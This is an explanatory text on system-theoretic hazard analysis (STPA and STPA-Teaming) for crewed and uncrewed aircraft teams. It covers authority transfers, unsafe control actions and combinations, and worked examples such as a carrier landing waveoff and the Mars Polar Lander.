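The person who receives control also needs more than the aircraft's position and speed. *Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024) links errors in transferring authority to how a human or machine interprets information. It lists intent, rules and authorities among the things whose transfer involves subjective judgement. For example, an operator who takes over wingman A can read its height from a display, but not the pilot's reason for sending it to the east quay first.

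The framework describes transfers of authority but doesn't specify when they should happen. Separate research on shared autonomy offers decision rules for this. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), these rules account for decision quality, delay and coordination overhead, and some extend to time-critical actions. The harbour team may do better with an early takeover by a poorly informed operator or a late one by a well-informed operator, depending on how close the lead is.

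### When authority moves and responsibility stays

Control responsibility does not automatically follow authority. During the window, planner A chooses the targets, but the pilot remains responsible for getting the pictures back in time. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) calls this an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent is authorised to perform an activity and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible agent then has the extra work of monitoring the other. The harbour pilot is worse off, because a silent lead can receive progress reports but cannot send a correction.

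Pilots found electric aircraft that take off vertically hard to control during the change from wing-borne to vertical flight, so designers proposed an automated hover mode. If the mode engages by itself below a certain ground speed, the automation gains authority whenever the aircraft slows past that speed, and pilots have to watch the displays to know whether they or the automation has control. Other designs would give the automation control over more or less of the deceleration.

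Monitoring is an imperfect remedy when authority and responsibility lie with different agents. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State of a cookie-delivery drone service, with five electric vehicles flying 30 missions, or 60 flights, in a day. One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The simulation added monitoring tasks wherever authority and responsibility were split. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and accuracy varied with how information was distributed across the team and when the check took place. Monitoring also added to the agents' workload, and as workload rose, they put off checks until it was too late for the checks to be useful. The agents were computational models and the study considered a single fault, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how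 well pilots would do. But people would also have to fit monitoring around other work.

### Changes in rank, membership and links

In a dynamic hierarchy, who directs whom changes during the mission. Suppose planner A starts to assign targets to both wingmen when the lead stops transmitting. Planner B then takes orders from a former peer, and has to return to the pilot's direction when the lead transmits again. Dynamic authority can leave the hierarchy unchanged. For example, a planner may be allowed to choose its own targets for twenty minutes while keeping the same superiors and gaining no subordinates.

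Dynamic membership means that controllers or vehicles join or leave the team. The obvious example is the loss of an expendable wingman. Members can also join in flight. Drake et al. (2022) studied a reconnaissance mission in which a crewed aircraft launches an uncrewed one and works with it and a ground control station. After the launch, the crew must keep clear of another aircraft and coordinate with another controller.

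Dynamic connectivity means that the links between controllers appear, weaken or vanish. Some of these changes are planned, such as the lead's radio silence. The controllers' own manoeuvres can also break a link. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) uses STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin's extension of STPA, to analyse a system where this can happen. Laser links need a clear line of sight and precise pointing, and the atmosphere can degrade them, so aircraft have to coordinate their flying to stay in contact. A pilot who turns to avoid traffic may cut the link needed to tell the wingman about the turn.

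Treating a team member as lost when only its communication link has failed is dangerous. If planner B receives nothing from wingman A, it may treat A as lost and take over A's half of the harbour. If only A's radio has failed, the two aircraft will then photograph the same quay at the same time.

### Adding the dynamics to the control structure

Kopeikin and colleagues provide a template, the generic collaborative control structure, for adding these dynamics to the diagram that STPA already uses. The template places human and automated controllers above a process they share. It has control arrows, as well as links for communication and observation between controllers.

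The main change is that each controller in the template has models of its collaborators, other controllers and the environment, as well as of the controlled process. The harbour pilot therefore needs beliefs about what planner A is trying to do and where wingman A is. In the template, controllers also have limited capacity, and the behaviour of automation depends on its mode.

For wingman A, the analysts would group the pilot, the operator, the planner and the separation monitor as one team above the autopilot and airframe. They would then mark each dynamic where it acts. For instance, they would mark shared authority at the planner, where the pilot's and operator's orders meet, and dynamic connectivity on the lead's position broadcast.

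A label alone adds little, so for each change the analysts should also record what triggers it and how every affected controller finds out. In the operator's takeover, the trigger is the operator's command, and the pilot and the operator learn that it has worked from wingman A's report of who is steering. But the diagram shows no way for wingman B to find out. Planner B will receive A's position but may still treat A's path as chosen by a planner with the same limits and habits as its own.

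It is unclear how complete the template is. Kopeikin's dissertation *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) describes a mechanism that builds all nine dynamics into control structure models, and then uses the models to search for unsafe combinations of control actions. Yet a year later, Neogi and colleagues write that a generic template would greatly help analysts, who for now derive new causal scenarios with heuristics. Neogi co-wrote the 2023 work, so they are unlikely to have overlooked it. They may mean a more detailed template, from which an analyst could read off the causes of an unsafe combination directly.

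### The survey of 101 interactions

To try out the framework, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature by their position on the seven dimensions and by which of the nine dynamics they showed. They then compared four groups, divided by whether the interactions involved machines or only humans, and by whether the systems were fielded. The fielded examples included formation flying, drone light shows and a system that automatically stops an aircraft from hitting the ground. The unfielded examples included crewed-uncrewed teams and a ground station that assists a lone airline pilot.

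They concluded that engineers are designing systems with these dynamics, and that the unfielded systems in the sample showed more complex interactions than the fielded ones. Neogi and colleagues add that the literature contains designs with each of the nine dynamics. They argue that regulators and industry need an accepted way to analyse the dynamics before such aircraft enter service.

The comparison of structure was less clear. According to one note on the talk's chart, machine interactions resemble human teams more closely in unfielded systems than in fielded ones, but another contains the opposite claim. The two notes presumably refer to different dimensions, in which case the new designs are becoming more like human teams in some respects and less like them in others.

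According to the talk, the survey is not a quantitative analysis representative of all systems. Neogi and colleagues explain that this is because the MIT team came across most of the examples while reviewing the literature on teaming. Such a search favours systems with elaborate teamwork, because teaming researchers write about those. The unfielded designs may also look more complex partly because they are still proposals, and engineers may drop some functions before the systems fly.

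Both problems weaken the comparison between fielded and unfielded systems. They matter much less for the claim that designs with these dynamics exist, since examples alone can support it. The survey also cannot show that nine dynamics are enough, because the classification recorded only whether each of the nine was present.

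## Finding unsafe actions by a single controller and their causes

In steps 3 and 4 of STPA, analysts go through the actions in the diagram one at a time, looking for unsafe control actions and their causes. In the harbour team, the ground operator's takeover of wingman A is worth examining early, because the operator's steering commands bypass the wingman's separation monitor.

### Four types of unsafe control action

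Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* sorts unsafe control actions (UCAs) into the four types in the first column of the table below. Only continuous actions can have the wrong duration. Steering a wingman is continuous because it lasts as long as the operator has control, but taking over the wingman is a single command.

| Type | Take over wingman A | Steer wingman A |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not take over when the planner has failed and the wingman is heading out of its airspace [H-2] | The operator gives no turn command when the wingman is heading for wingman B [H-1] |
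| Given | The operator takes over while the separation monitor is turning the wingman away from another aircraft [H-1] | The operator turns the wingman left when the lead is 200 metres to its left [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | The operator takes over after a planner failure, but too late to keep the wingman inside its airspace [H-2] | The operator starts a turn after the last point from which the wingman could stay inside its airspace [H-2] |
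| Wrong duration | Not applicable | The operator stops a turn before the wingman is heading back into its airspace [H-2] |

Each entry gives the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazards. The context matters most because designers would not include a takeover that was always unsafe. The analysts therefore have to identify the conditions that make it unsafe.

A common mistake is to write down the outcome of an action instead of its context. "The operator takes over and causes a collision" gives designers no condition to guard against. Another is to describe what the controller believes. "The operator takes over in the mistaken belief that the planner has failed" covers only one cause and leaves out an operator who knows that the planner works but dislikes its route. The context should therefore describe the true state of the system, and analysts should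 leave the controller's beliefs until step 4.

An unsafe action stays on the list even if the design has a safeguard against it. The separation monitor should replace any route that passes too close to the lead, but near the harbour it receives no position reports from the lead. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method for this reason, and add that engineers would want to prevent the unsafe action even if the safeguard worked.

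They also call the four types provably complete. A controller either gives an action or does not, and an action that it gives starts at some moment and may last for some time. Giving too much, too little or in the wrong direction counts as giving a harmful action. But only the list of types is complete. An analyst who doesn't think of a takeover in the middle of an avoiding turn will leave it out of the table, however careful they are.

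Negating each UCA gives a constraint on the controller. The operator must take over when the planner has failed and the wingman is leaving its airspace, but must not take over while the separation monitor is turning the wingman away from another aircraft. If both situations arise at once, the operator cannot satisfy both constraints. Designers could avoid this conflict by keeping the monitor active during a takeover.

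### Working back to the causes

In step 4 the analysts look for two kinds of loss scenario. In one, a controller chooses an unsafe action. In the other, the controller chooses a safe action, but the equipment or the controlled process does not carry it out properly.

A controller may choose an unsafe action because it has broken down, its decision rule is flawed, another controller has given it an unsafe order, or its process model is wrong. The process model can be wrong because feedback was incorrect, late, lost or never included in the design, or because the controller misread or ignored correct feedback.

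The aircraft brake computer in the handbook is an example of misread feedback. When the wheels lock in a skid, their speed sensors may correctly report zero for a moment. The computer may then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, although the aircraft is still moving down the runway.

A restart can also leave a controller with a wrong model. TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in flight. A wingman's planner that restarts over the harbour might similarly revert to the airspace limits it had at take-off.

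Leveson and Thomas describe a fatal accident in which a military aircraft carried out a command hours late. A maintenance worker had engaged a mechanical interlock to stop the bomb bay door from closing. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close, but it did not move. The command was still pending several hours later when the worker released the interlock, and the door closed and killed him. An analyst who checked only whether the door would close on command could have missed this hazard, because the door did close, but too late.

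The handbook advises starting from the unsafe action and working backwards. Listing every possible flaw and then checking whether it could cause harm is hopeless for a complex system, according to the handbook.

### One operator and a fleet

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, identified how one control action could be unsafe and worked from there to design recommendations. In their model, as in the arrangement described earlier, an automated fleet controller proposes plans for several uncrewed aircraft and an operator approves or denies them. The operator first states the mission's aim, and the fleet controller sends approved tasks to a flight controller on each aircraft.

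The paper cites early studies in which a single operator could control only four or five vehicles directly but could supervise about twelve.

Approving a plan can be unsafe in three ways:

- The operator does not approve a plan that meets the flight or mission objectives.
- The operator approves a plan that does not meet them.
- The operator approves a good plan so late that it no longer meets them.

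The wrong-duration type does not apply, because approval is a single command. The paper links each of the other three types to all its example hazards, which are an unfinished mission, structural damage to an aircraft, and aircraft too close together or too far apart. For withheld approval, the link depends on what the aircraft do while they wait. Waiting may be harmless if they circle in clear airspace but not if they continue with an old plan, and the model doesn't specify which they do.

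Johnson and colleagues give three example causes of late approval. In one, a plan is not urgent when the fleet controller proposes it, but becomes urgent when the mission or the environment changes, and the system has no way to alert the operator. An operator who reasonably handles requests in order of arrival will therefore approve the plan too late.

They recommend that the system alert the operator when a task becomes time-critical. This leaves open how the alert should work and how feedback on urgent tasks should differ from feedback on other tasks. The recommendation also requires the fleet controller, or some other part of the system, to detect the urgency before reporting it.

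Another cause is the endless replanning mentioned earlier, which prevents the operator from ever finishing a review. The workload can be impossible even without revisions. If each of twelve aircraft needs a new plan every five minutes and each review takes 30 seconds, the operator would need six minutes to review every five minutes' worth of plans.

The recommendation is that constant updates must never prevent the operator from giving input, but designers decide how to ensure this. They could freeze a plan while the operator reviews it, but the plan can go out of date during the review, which brings back the problem of late approval. Johnson and colleagues therefore want analysts to repeat STPA after each design change.

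Their last example is a plan that goes out of date between approval and execution. They give five possible reasons:

- The operator can approve plans far in advance.
- Interference or degraded equipment delays the orders to the aircraft.
- The operator cannot modify a plan after approving it.
- The fleet controller produced an infeasible plan.
- The system cannot detect changes that invalidate an approved plan.

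Analysts need to determine which controller should check that an approved plan is still appropriate. If no controller has that responsibility, the operator may leave the check to the fleet controller, whose process model may represent every approved plan as appropriate.

The full analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of thoroughness because it depends on how finely the analysts divide the causes. The out-of-date plan, for example, could count as one scenario or five. There were almost as many open questions as recommendations, which suggests that much of STPA's value at the concept stage lies in showing designers which decisions they have yet to make.

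A simulation might not have raised the same questions. Johnson and colleagues point out that simulations reveal only what they test, often with fixed configurations and reliable automation. For example, if no plan becomes urgent halfway through a review in the simulation, the experimenter will not see whether the operator would miss the change.

The master's thesis *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2021), a longer treatment of the same problem, goes further and claims that no traditional technique can give recommendations early in development. This seems too strong, because aircraft engineers already assess the hazards of a system's functions before they choose its parts. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that such techniques help little with interactions like endless replanning.

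### A landing that the automation aborts

In the fleet study, the operator has to keep up with the automation. In another example, the operator expects one thing to happen next while the automation's model predicts another, and neither has any indication of the mismatch.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a talk by Bowers and Thomas, includes an example that Thomas devised. An uncrewed aircraft is about to land on an aircraft carrier with little fuel left. The remote operator expects it to land, but the automation orders a waveoff, meaning the aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. The automation in this example follows an explicit rule, although most of the talk is about flight tests of a learned controller.

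Here, when fuel is too low, the automation's unsafe action is ordering a waveoff, and the operator's is not ordering a forced landing.

| | Automation | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | High sideslip at altitude, but no measurement of the crosswind | Low fuel, and a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable |
| Process model | The crosswind is too strong for a landing | The aircraft will land |
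| Decision | Order a waveoff at once | Leave the landing to the automation |

Sideslip is the angle between the direction an aircraft points and the direction it moves through the air. The software treats sideslip at a certain height as roughly equal to the crosswind at the landing site. The designers considered a separate crosswind measurement redundant. The operator has a report of the wind at the landing site, but the automation doesn't receive it, and the operator doesn't receive the automation's crosswind estimate.

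Each controller draws a reasonable conclusion from the information it has. The operator gets confirmation that the aircraft will land, but it doesn't account for crosswind, and the waveoff then comes without warning.

The operator will probably request another landing. If the sideslip is still high, the automation will apply the same rule and abort again, and each attempt uses more fuel. By the time the operator understands what is happening and overrides the automation, there may not be enough fuel left for another approach.

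The analysis finds several flaws even though no component has failed. The software relies on a poor proxy for crosswind and aborts before it can take a measurement at a lower altitude. It also gives crosswind priority over low fuel. The operator lacks a warning, and the procedures have gaps.

Fixing only one of these flaws would not be enough. A crosswind sensor would correct the automation's process model, but the aircraft would still abort a landing in a strong crosswind when it had almost no fuel, even though a risky landing might be better than running out of fuel over the sea. Showing the operator the automation's crosswind estimate would correct the operator's process model, but would help only if the operator still had time to override the automation.

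### How people form and update mental models

The carrier operator is wrong only about what the automation will do, not about the wind or the fuel. An analyst who writes "operator error" hides which belief was wrong. In an appendix on human controllers, Leveson and Thomas avoid this by separating a person's beliefs into four mental models: of the environment, the automation, the controlled process and other controllers. The analyst then looks for reasons each model might differ from reality.

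People update these models from displays, from what others tell them, from what they see and feel, and from their own commands. Someone who has ordered an action tends to assume it has happened, which could explain why the harbour operator believes for two seconds that a takeover has worked. Engineers can check software for this error, but it is harder to rule out in a person.

Mode changes are another common source of trouble. In the loss of Air France flight 447, ice blocked a pressure probe and the autopilot shut itself off. The flight control system kept working, but switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. To keep an accurate model, the crew had to notice both changes and understand what the second meant for their control inputs.

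Accident investigators often describe such problems as a loss of "situation awareness". Leveson and Thomas object that people commonly use the term without defining it carefully, and treat it simply as a mismatch between a person's mental models and the real state. By contrast, *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) includes situation awareness in its model of how people update their beliefs, using Mica Endsley's three levels of perception, comprehension and projection. The levels help to locate the carrier operator's problem: the operator perceives and understands the fuel and wind reports, but projects the wrong future. To explain the mistake, the analyst also needs to know that the operator never received the automation's crosswind estimate.

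In the 2017 MIT thesis *Engineering for humans*, France argued that STPA gave analysts too little help with questions like this. France's extension directs them to ask why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate at the time. As a case study, the thesis compares four versions of an automated parking system to see how the level of automation affects what the driver might do wrong.

Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, later applied the extension to the safety pilot of an uncrewed high-altitude aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. Stoll listed the variables in the pilot's mental models, then the flaws in those models that could lead to particular unsafe actions.

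Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, offers more detailed prompts, based on research into memory, attention, bias and decision-making. They are meant for teams without much training in human factors. Some of them fit mixed teams well:

- A person gets so much information that they focus on one source and miss a conflict with another.
- A person under time pressure falls back on a simpler mental model.
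- A person follows a familiar routine that no longer suits the system after a change.
- A person tries an action to find out what state the system is in, without knowing that the action is hazardous in that state.

The carrier operator's second landing request may be an example of the last of these. It is a sensible way to check whether the first waveoff was a fluke, but it uses fuel.

Harrington also replaces the machine's current mode with the person's current goal, because people respond differently to the same information when they want different things. An operator who mainly wants to get wingman A out before the airspace closes may approve a route they would otherwise reject.

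These prompts omit skill-based behaviour, the fast and largely automatic actions that people perform with practice, because Harrington was mainly interested in managers and organisations. This omission matters for pilots, since a lead pilot's hand-flying in formation consists largely of such actions. The prompts may also make a team overconfident. Leveson and Thomas strongly recommend involving human factors experts and warn against using even their own model as a checklist.

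### Thomas's four classes of scenario

The sentence form of step 3 makes it easy to see what an entry lacks. Step 4 long had no similar structure, and practitioners told Thomas that it felt ad hoc. The method in Thomas (2024), *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, starts with four broad scenarios for every UCA, one for each of four places in the control loop where the problem could arise.

| Place in the loop | General form | When the operator approves a plan too late |
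|---|---|---|
| Controller | The inputs show the true context, but the controller acts unsafely | The display shows in time that the plan is urgent, but the operator is still reviewing another |
| Feedback | The inputs do not adequately show the true context | The plan becomes urgent, but the display does not change |
| Control path | The controller acts safely, but the process does not receive the safe action | The operator approves in time, but the approval reaches the fleet controller late |
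| Controlled process | The process receives the safe action, but does not respond safely | The fleet controller gets the approval in time, but interference delays its orders to the aircraft |

The wording differs slightly for each of the four types of UCA, so there are sixteen templates altogether.

This sorting can expose misplaced scenarios. The fleet study lists a plan going out of date after approval as a cause of late approval. But if the operator approved the plan far in advance, the approval came too early. If the plan was infeasible from the start, the problem was that the operator approved it at all. If interference delayed the orders, the operator may have done nothing wrong. These cases need different remedies, and an alert about urgency would not address any of them.

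Where a scenario falls in the control loop also depends on how the analyst words the context. In the carrier example, the context of the waveoff is low fuel. If the automation has a correct fuel reading, the scenario is assigned to the controller, even though the misleading information was about the wind. Thomas allows for this by noting that other inputs may conflict with the correct one or override it. An analyst who checked only the fuel gauge would miss the misleading wind information.

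Thomas's main worked example is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed during its descent to Mars. When its legs deployed, they vibrated, and the footpad sensors sent a brief touchdown signal. The software shut down the descent engines as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour. In this example, the unsafe control action (UCA) is the thruster controller disabling the thrusters while the lander is in the air.

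In the feedback scenario for this UCA, the touchdown signal doesn't show that the lander is in the air. Thomas asks analysts to explain each scenario both with and without a failure. If nothing failed, the sensor responded to its input as specified, so the analyst looks for something other than a landing that could produce the same input, such as leg vibration.

The remedy is different in the controller scenario, where the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air but the controller disables the thrusters anyway. One solution in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) is to require the software to prevent a shutdown unless a landing signal is active at that moment. The real software lacked this requirement, and the failure-based safety assessment had overlooked it. An analyst who considered only failures might have been reassured that sensor failures could cause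 a shutdown only if several happened at once, but the controller could disable the thrusters without any sensor failing.

As this example suggests, analysts can look for solutions before they have worked out every detailed cause. Thomas alternates between the two, going from broad scenarios to broad solutions, then to refined scenarios and refined solutions. If a mechanical interlock rules out a broad scenario completely, there may be little reason to list all the ways it could arise. The older advice to work backwards from each UCA gives no such stopping point.

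To refine a scenario, analysts can ask people who know the system why a controller would make that decision. In one real project, experts came up with several causes that involved no failure in under 15 minutes. For more rigour, analysts can go through a general model of a controller and ask whether its responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode or other inputs would explain the action. For the carrier automation, they would find the misread sideslip under interpretation of inputs and the priority of crosswind over fuel under the decision rule.

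Thomas lists tests of the method over eight years in nuclear power, space, cars, aviation and software, including Robertson's wingman study and Kopeikin's dissertation. In every case, the method found causes that people had overlooked. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because Thomas developed the method and a second search with almost any method would probably find something new. Thomas also reports less repetition and more consistent results between analysts. But the method has more rules and takes longer to teach, and it's unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

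Another claimed advantage is that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. This is plausible for the four broad scenarios, since the inputs either show the context adequately or don't, and the process either receives the safe action or doesn't. It is much less plausible for the detailed causes, because Thomas's lists of common causes end in "etc." and an analyst could not have learned from a proof that the lander's legs vibrate.

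Outside aerospace, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses Thomas's four scenarios as guiding questions for AI systems, and a presentation at the STAMP Workshop (2026) applied them to an engineer who looks after an online service.

When an order from one controller causes another's unsafe action, Thomas has the analysts record that order as a UCA too and trace its causes in the same way. This lets them follow a chain of unsafe orders through a team. But it doesn't help with two actions that are each safe alone and hazardous only in combination, because neither would be on the list of UCAs.

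## Finding unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers

Suppose wingman A is on a course that will take it within 150 metres of wingman B, and A's autopilot accepts turn commands from both the ground operator and A's own automation. Analysts who check one controller at a time would record two unsafe control actions: the operator does not order A to break off (turn away from its course), and neither does the automation. Negating these gives two constraints, that the operator must order a break-off and that the automation must also order one.

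Suppose both controllers comply with their constraints. The operator orders a left turn, and two seconds later the automation orders a right turn. The autopilot obeys the latest order, but each controller repeats its own when A does not turn as expected, so the wingman weaves along roughly its old course towards B. Either turn alone would have been safe. Analysing the controllers one by one did not reveal the conflict, and the constraints produced by that analysis helped to cause it.

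Ordinary STPA can express such a case, and analysts do find some conflicts this way. "The operator orders a left turn while the automation is ordering a right turn" is a valid UCA, with the other controller's action as part of the context. In *System-Theoretic Requirements Definition for Human Interactions on Future Rotary-Wing Aircraft*, Yoo, Kopeikin and colleagues applied ordinary STPA to a concept for a helicopter that can fly with or without a crew and works with uncrewed aircraft. One unsafe action they identified is the operator moving the controls before the autonomous mode has disengaged. In one scenario, the software overrules the operator because it has detected another aircraft nearby, which may be only a transponder signal faked by an attacker. In another, a remote operator switches the helicopter to manual flight while the operator who should be flying it still expects the software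 to carry out the next manoeuvre.

But the analysts had to think of each of these contexts themselves. Standard STPA has them examine every controller and every action, but not every pairing of one controller's action with another's. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* similarly questions whether STPA can deal with emergent behaviour in systems of systems, using a fleet of vehicles as its case study.

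Kopeikin developed STPA-Teaming to make this search systematic. It changes three of STPA's four steps. In step 2, analysts add the nine collaborative control dynamics to the control structure. In step 3, they look for unsafe combinations of control actions (UCCAs), which are sets of actions or omissions by two or more controllers that together lead to a hazard. In step 4, they look for causes of those combinations in how the controllers work together.

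### Gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches

The search in step 3 covers four problems with authority that Kopeikin finds in teams. In the terms used so far, they can be defined as follows:

- An authority gap exists when a situation requires an action and no controller gives it effectively. Perhaps nobody has the authority, or everyone who has it leaves the action to someone else.
- An authority overlap exists when two or more controllers act on the same process and their actions interfere.
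- A transfer problem arises when authority passes between controllers too early, too late or incompletely, or when one of them does not know that it has passed.
- An authority mismatch is the split described earlier, in which authority and control responsibility lie with different controllers.

Shared authority, such as the lead pilot and the ground operator have over planner A, becomes an overlap only when the controllers' orders conflict.

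An event can also fit more than one definition. The helicopter's unnoticed switch to manual flight is a transfer problem, and it leads to a gap because nobody flies the manoeuvre.

Closing a gap can open an overlap, as the two turns at the start of this section did, and preventing an overlap can open a gap. To prevent an overlap, one requirement in Yoo and colleagues' study forbids remote operators from overriding onboard operators who are actively controlling or supervising the aircraft. But if the onboard operator is nominally supervising and has passed out, a remote operator who obeys the requirement cannot step in. An analyst who looks for only one of the two problems could easily approve a design that has the other.

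### Counting the combinations

To find gaps and overlaps, Kopeikin and colleagues list every way the controllers could give or withhold their actions. Each action is a yes-or-no choice, so there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations for *n* controllers with *m* actions each. Two controllers with two actions each have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and three controllers with three actions each have 2⁹ = 512.

The analyst writes each combination as a sentence that extends the standard form for an unsafe control action (UCA). The sentence lists the control actions that each controller gives and withholds, then the context and the hazard. An example is "The ground operator takes control and does not order a break-off, and the automation orders a break-off and does not take control, when wingman A is on course to pass within 150 metres of wingman B [H-1]."

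The list soon becomes too long to check by hand. If each of the harbour team's six controllers had only two actions, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 68 hours to check them for a single context.

In practice, not every controller can give every action, so the exponent is the number of possible controller-action pairs. For instance, a separation monitor cannot assign a photography task, so analysts can drop every combination in which it does. They should be more careful with a controller that is technically able to act but lacks permission. The hazard Yoo and colleagues describe was that the operator could move the controls before the autonomous mode disengaged, although this was not allowed.

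A more detailed control structure also takes more work to analyze, because each extra controller-action pair doubles the number of combinations. In ordinary STPA, an extra control action adds only one row to the table of UCAs.

### "Take control" and "break off"

For example, a satellite link fails while the ground operator is steering wingman A. The link is soon working again, but nobody is steering A, which has kept its last heading and will come within 150 metres of B.

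Suppose the designers now let both the operator and the automation take control of the steering, so each has the actions "take control" and "break off". The autopilot carries out a break-off only if it comes from a controller that has taken control. If both have taken control, it follows the latest steering order. The analysts treat the planner and the separation monitor as one controller for now, though they would have to split them again later.

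The table below shows all sixteen combinations, with the operator's choices down the side and the automation's across the top.

| Operator | Automation does neither | Automation only takes control | Automation only breaks off | Automation does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does neither | Hazardous: gap in control and break-off | Hazardous: gap in break-off | Hazardous: gap in control | Safe |
| Only takes control | Hazardous: gap in break-off | Hazardous: overlap in control, gap in break-off | Hazardous: gap, because the break-off has no effect | Hazardous: overlap in control |
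| Only breaks off | Hazardous: gap in control | Hazardous: gap, because the break-off has no effect | Hazardous: overlap in break-off, gap in control | Safe |
| Does both | Safe | Hazardous: overlap in control | Safe | Hazardous: overlap in control and break-off |

Twelve of the sixteen combinations are hazardous. In the four safe ones, exactly one controller takes control, and that controller breaks off.

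The two entries in which the break-off has no effect are the easiest to overlook, because the team as a whole has taken every action the situation requires. One member has control of the wingman, but a different member orders it to turn.

Such a combination can also involve a mismatch between responsibility and control. In the harbour team's list of responsibilities, the separation monitor must keep A 150 metres from other aircraft (R-6), while the operator has this duty only when steering a wingman whose planner has failed (R-4). If the operator takes over for another reason, such as to avoid a closed airspace, the monitor is still responsible for the distance but cannot change it. The sixteen combinations record only actions and omissions, so analysts have to compare each one with the assigned responsibilities to find this mismatch.

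These verdicts all hold for one context. If A instead has no other aircraft near it and is making the last photographic pass that time allows, the four safe combinations become hazardous, because each of them ends the pass and the pictures never reach the ground [H-3]. The analysts therefore have to repeat the exercise for every context that might change the verdicts, and the counting does not help them find those contexts.

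"Both break off" also says nothing about direction. Two left turns may be harmless, whereas a left and a right turn cancel out.

### Which action starts or ends first

In the sixteen combinations, a takeover counts the same whether it comes before or after a break-off, so Kopeikin and colleagues use a second table for timing. In each row, the start or end of one action comes before the start or end of another. This gives eight rows for two actions, four where the first action's start or end comes earlier and four where the second's does.

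The eight rows might look like this for the operator's period of control and the automation's break-off turn. In every row, A will pass too close to B unless A turns, and the operator's takeover bypasses the automation.

| Order of events | One way in which it is hazardous |
|---|---|
| Operator takes control before the automation starts its turn | The operator does not turn A, and the automation's order has no effect |
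| Operator takes control before the automation ends its turn | The takeover cuts the turn short |
| Operator hands back before the automation starts its turn | The automation takes too long to notice that it has control again |
| Operator hands back before the automation ends its turn | The automation resumes a turn that it planned from an old position |
| Automation starts its turn before the operator takes control | The operator mistakes the turn for a fault and steers A back |
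| Automation starts its turn before the operator hands back | The order has no effect, but the automation treats it as carried out |
| Automation ends its turn before the operator takes control | The operator does not know why A turned and steers it back towards B |
| Automation ends its turn before the operator hands back | The automation considers B dealt with and does not turn again |

Most of these problems involve the transfer of control, and examining the sixteen combinations would not reveal them. In the last row, for example, the automation has ordered a break-off and will soon regain control, which looks like one of the safe entries.

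Each row compares only two events, so a single sequence can match more than one row. If the automation starts a turn and the operator takes over halfway through, the second and fifth rows both apply. Analysts who count every row as a finding will therefore count some problems twice.

The eight rows pair two different actions, but a handover often involves one action that both controllers can give. Control overlaps if the operator starts to steer before the automation stops, and there is a gap if the automation stops first. Since Kopeikin's method explicitly covers transfers, analysts should also compare when each controller starts and stops the same action.

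### Reducing the list by abstraction

Kopeikin handles the growing number of combinations with an algorithm based on abstraction that also automates part of the work. The principle is to group combinations that differ only in details that do not yet matter, judge the group as a whole, and look at its members separately only if the judgement might not apply to all of them. The three steps below illustrate this principle with the harbour example and are not the thesis's own algorithm.

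1. Treat the team as one controller. Ask only whether anybody takes control and whether anybody breaks off. This gives four groups. Three of them lack control, a break-off or both, so all their members are hazardous. Those three judgements settle seven of the sixteen combinations. The fourth group, in which somebody takes control and somebody breaks off, contains the other nine.
2. Count the controllers. Within the fourth group, ask whether one controller or more than one takes control. If more than one does, the result is an overlap, which settles another three combinations. Six remain.
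3. Ask how the actions relate. Does the controller with control also order the break-off? In four of the six combinations it does, and A turns away. In the other two it does not.

The analysts have made eight judgements instead of sixteen, with four in the first step and two in each of the others. The reduction is small, but the same eight judgements would also work for a larger team. If the lead pilot could also take control and break off, there would be 64 combinations, of which 12 are safe, and the analysts could sort them with the same three steps without making any new judgements.

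This works only while the controllers are interchangeable. If the operator's orders take a second longer to arrive than the automation's, there may be a moment when the automation can still break off in time but the operator cannot. The analysts then have to name the controllers and split the group further.

Stopping too soon is a greater danger. At the end of the first step, the fourth group looks safe because the team has both taken control and broken off. An analyst who set it aside there would miss five hazardous combinations, including both in which the wrong member gives the order. Ordinary STPA would also find most of the gaps still visible at that level, so the missed combinations would be those that most needed a team analysis. Analysts should discard a group only if they can explain why it is harmless no matter which member does what.

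Software can generate the combinations, remove those that the controllers cannot produce, group the rest, write out the sentences and apply a verdict on a group to all its members. People still have to supply the contexts and decide what is hazardous. In the harbour example, a program could mark all sixteen combinations by applying one rule, that exactly one controller must take control and must also break off. But writing that rule requires knowing how the autopilot treats competing orders, which the designers may not have decided at the concept stage.

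### From a combination to its causes

For each UCCA, the analysts then look for possible causes. Kopeikin and colleagues divide this search into four parts, which can be illustrated with the combination in which the operator has control of wingman A but only the automation orders it to break off.

First, the analysts consider what inside each controller could lead to its part of the combination. The operator may have taken control to keep A inside its airspace and be thinking about the boundary. The automation may have detected B and responded as its designers intended.

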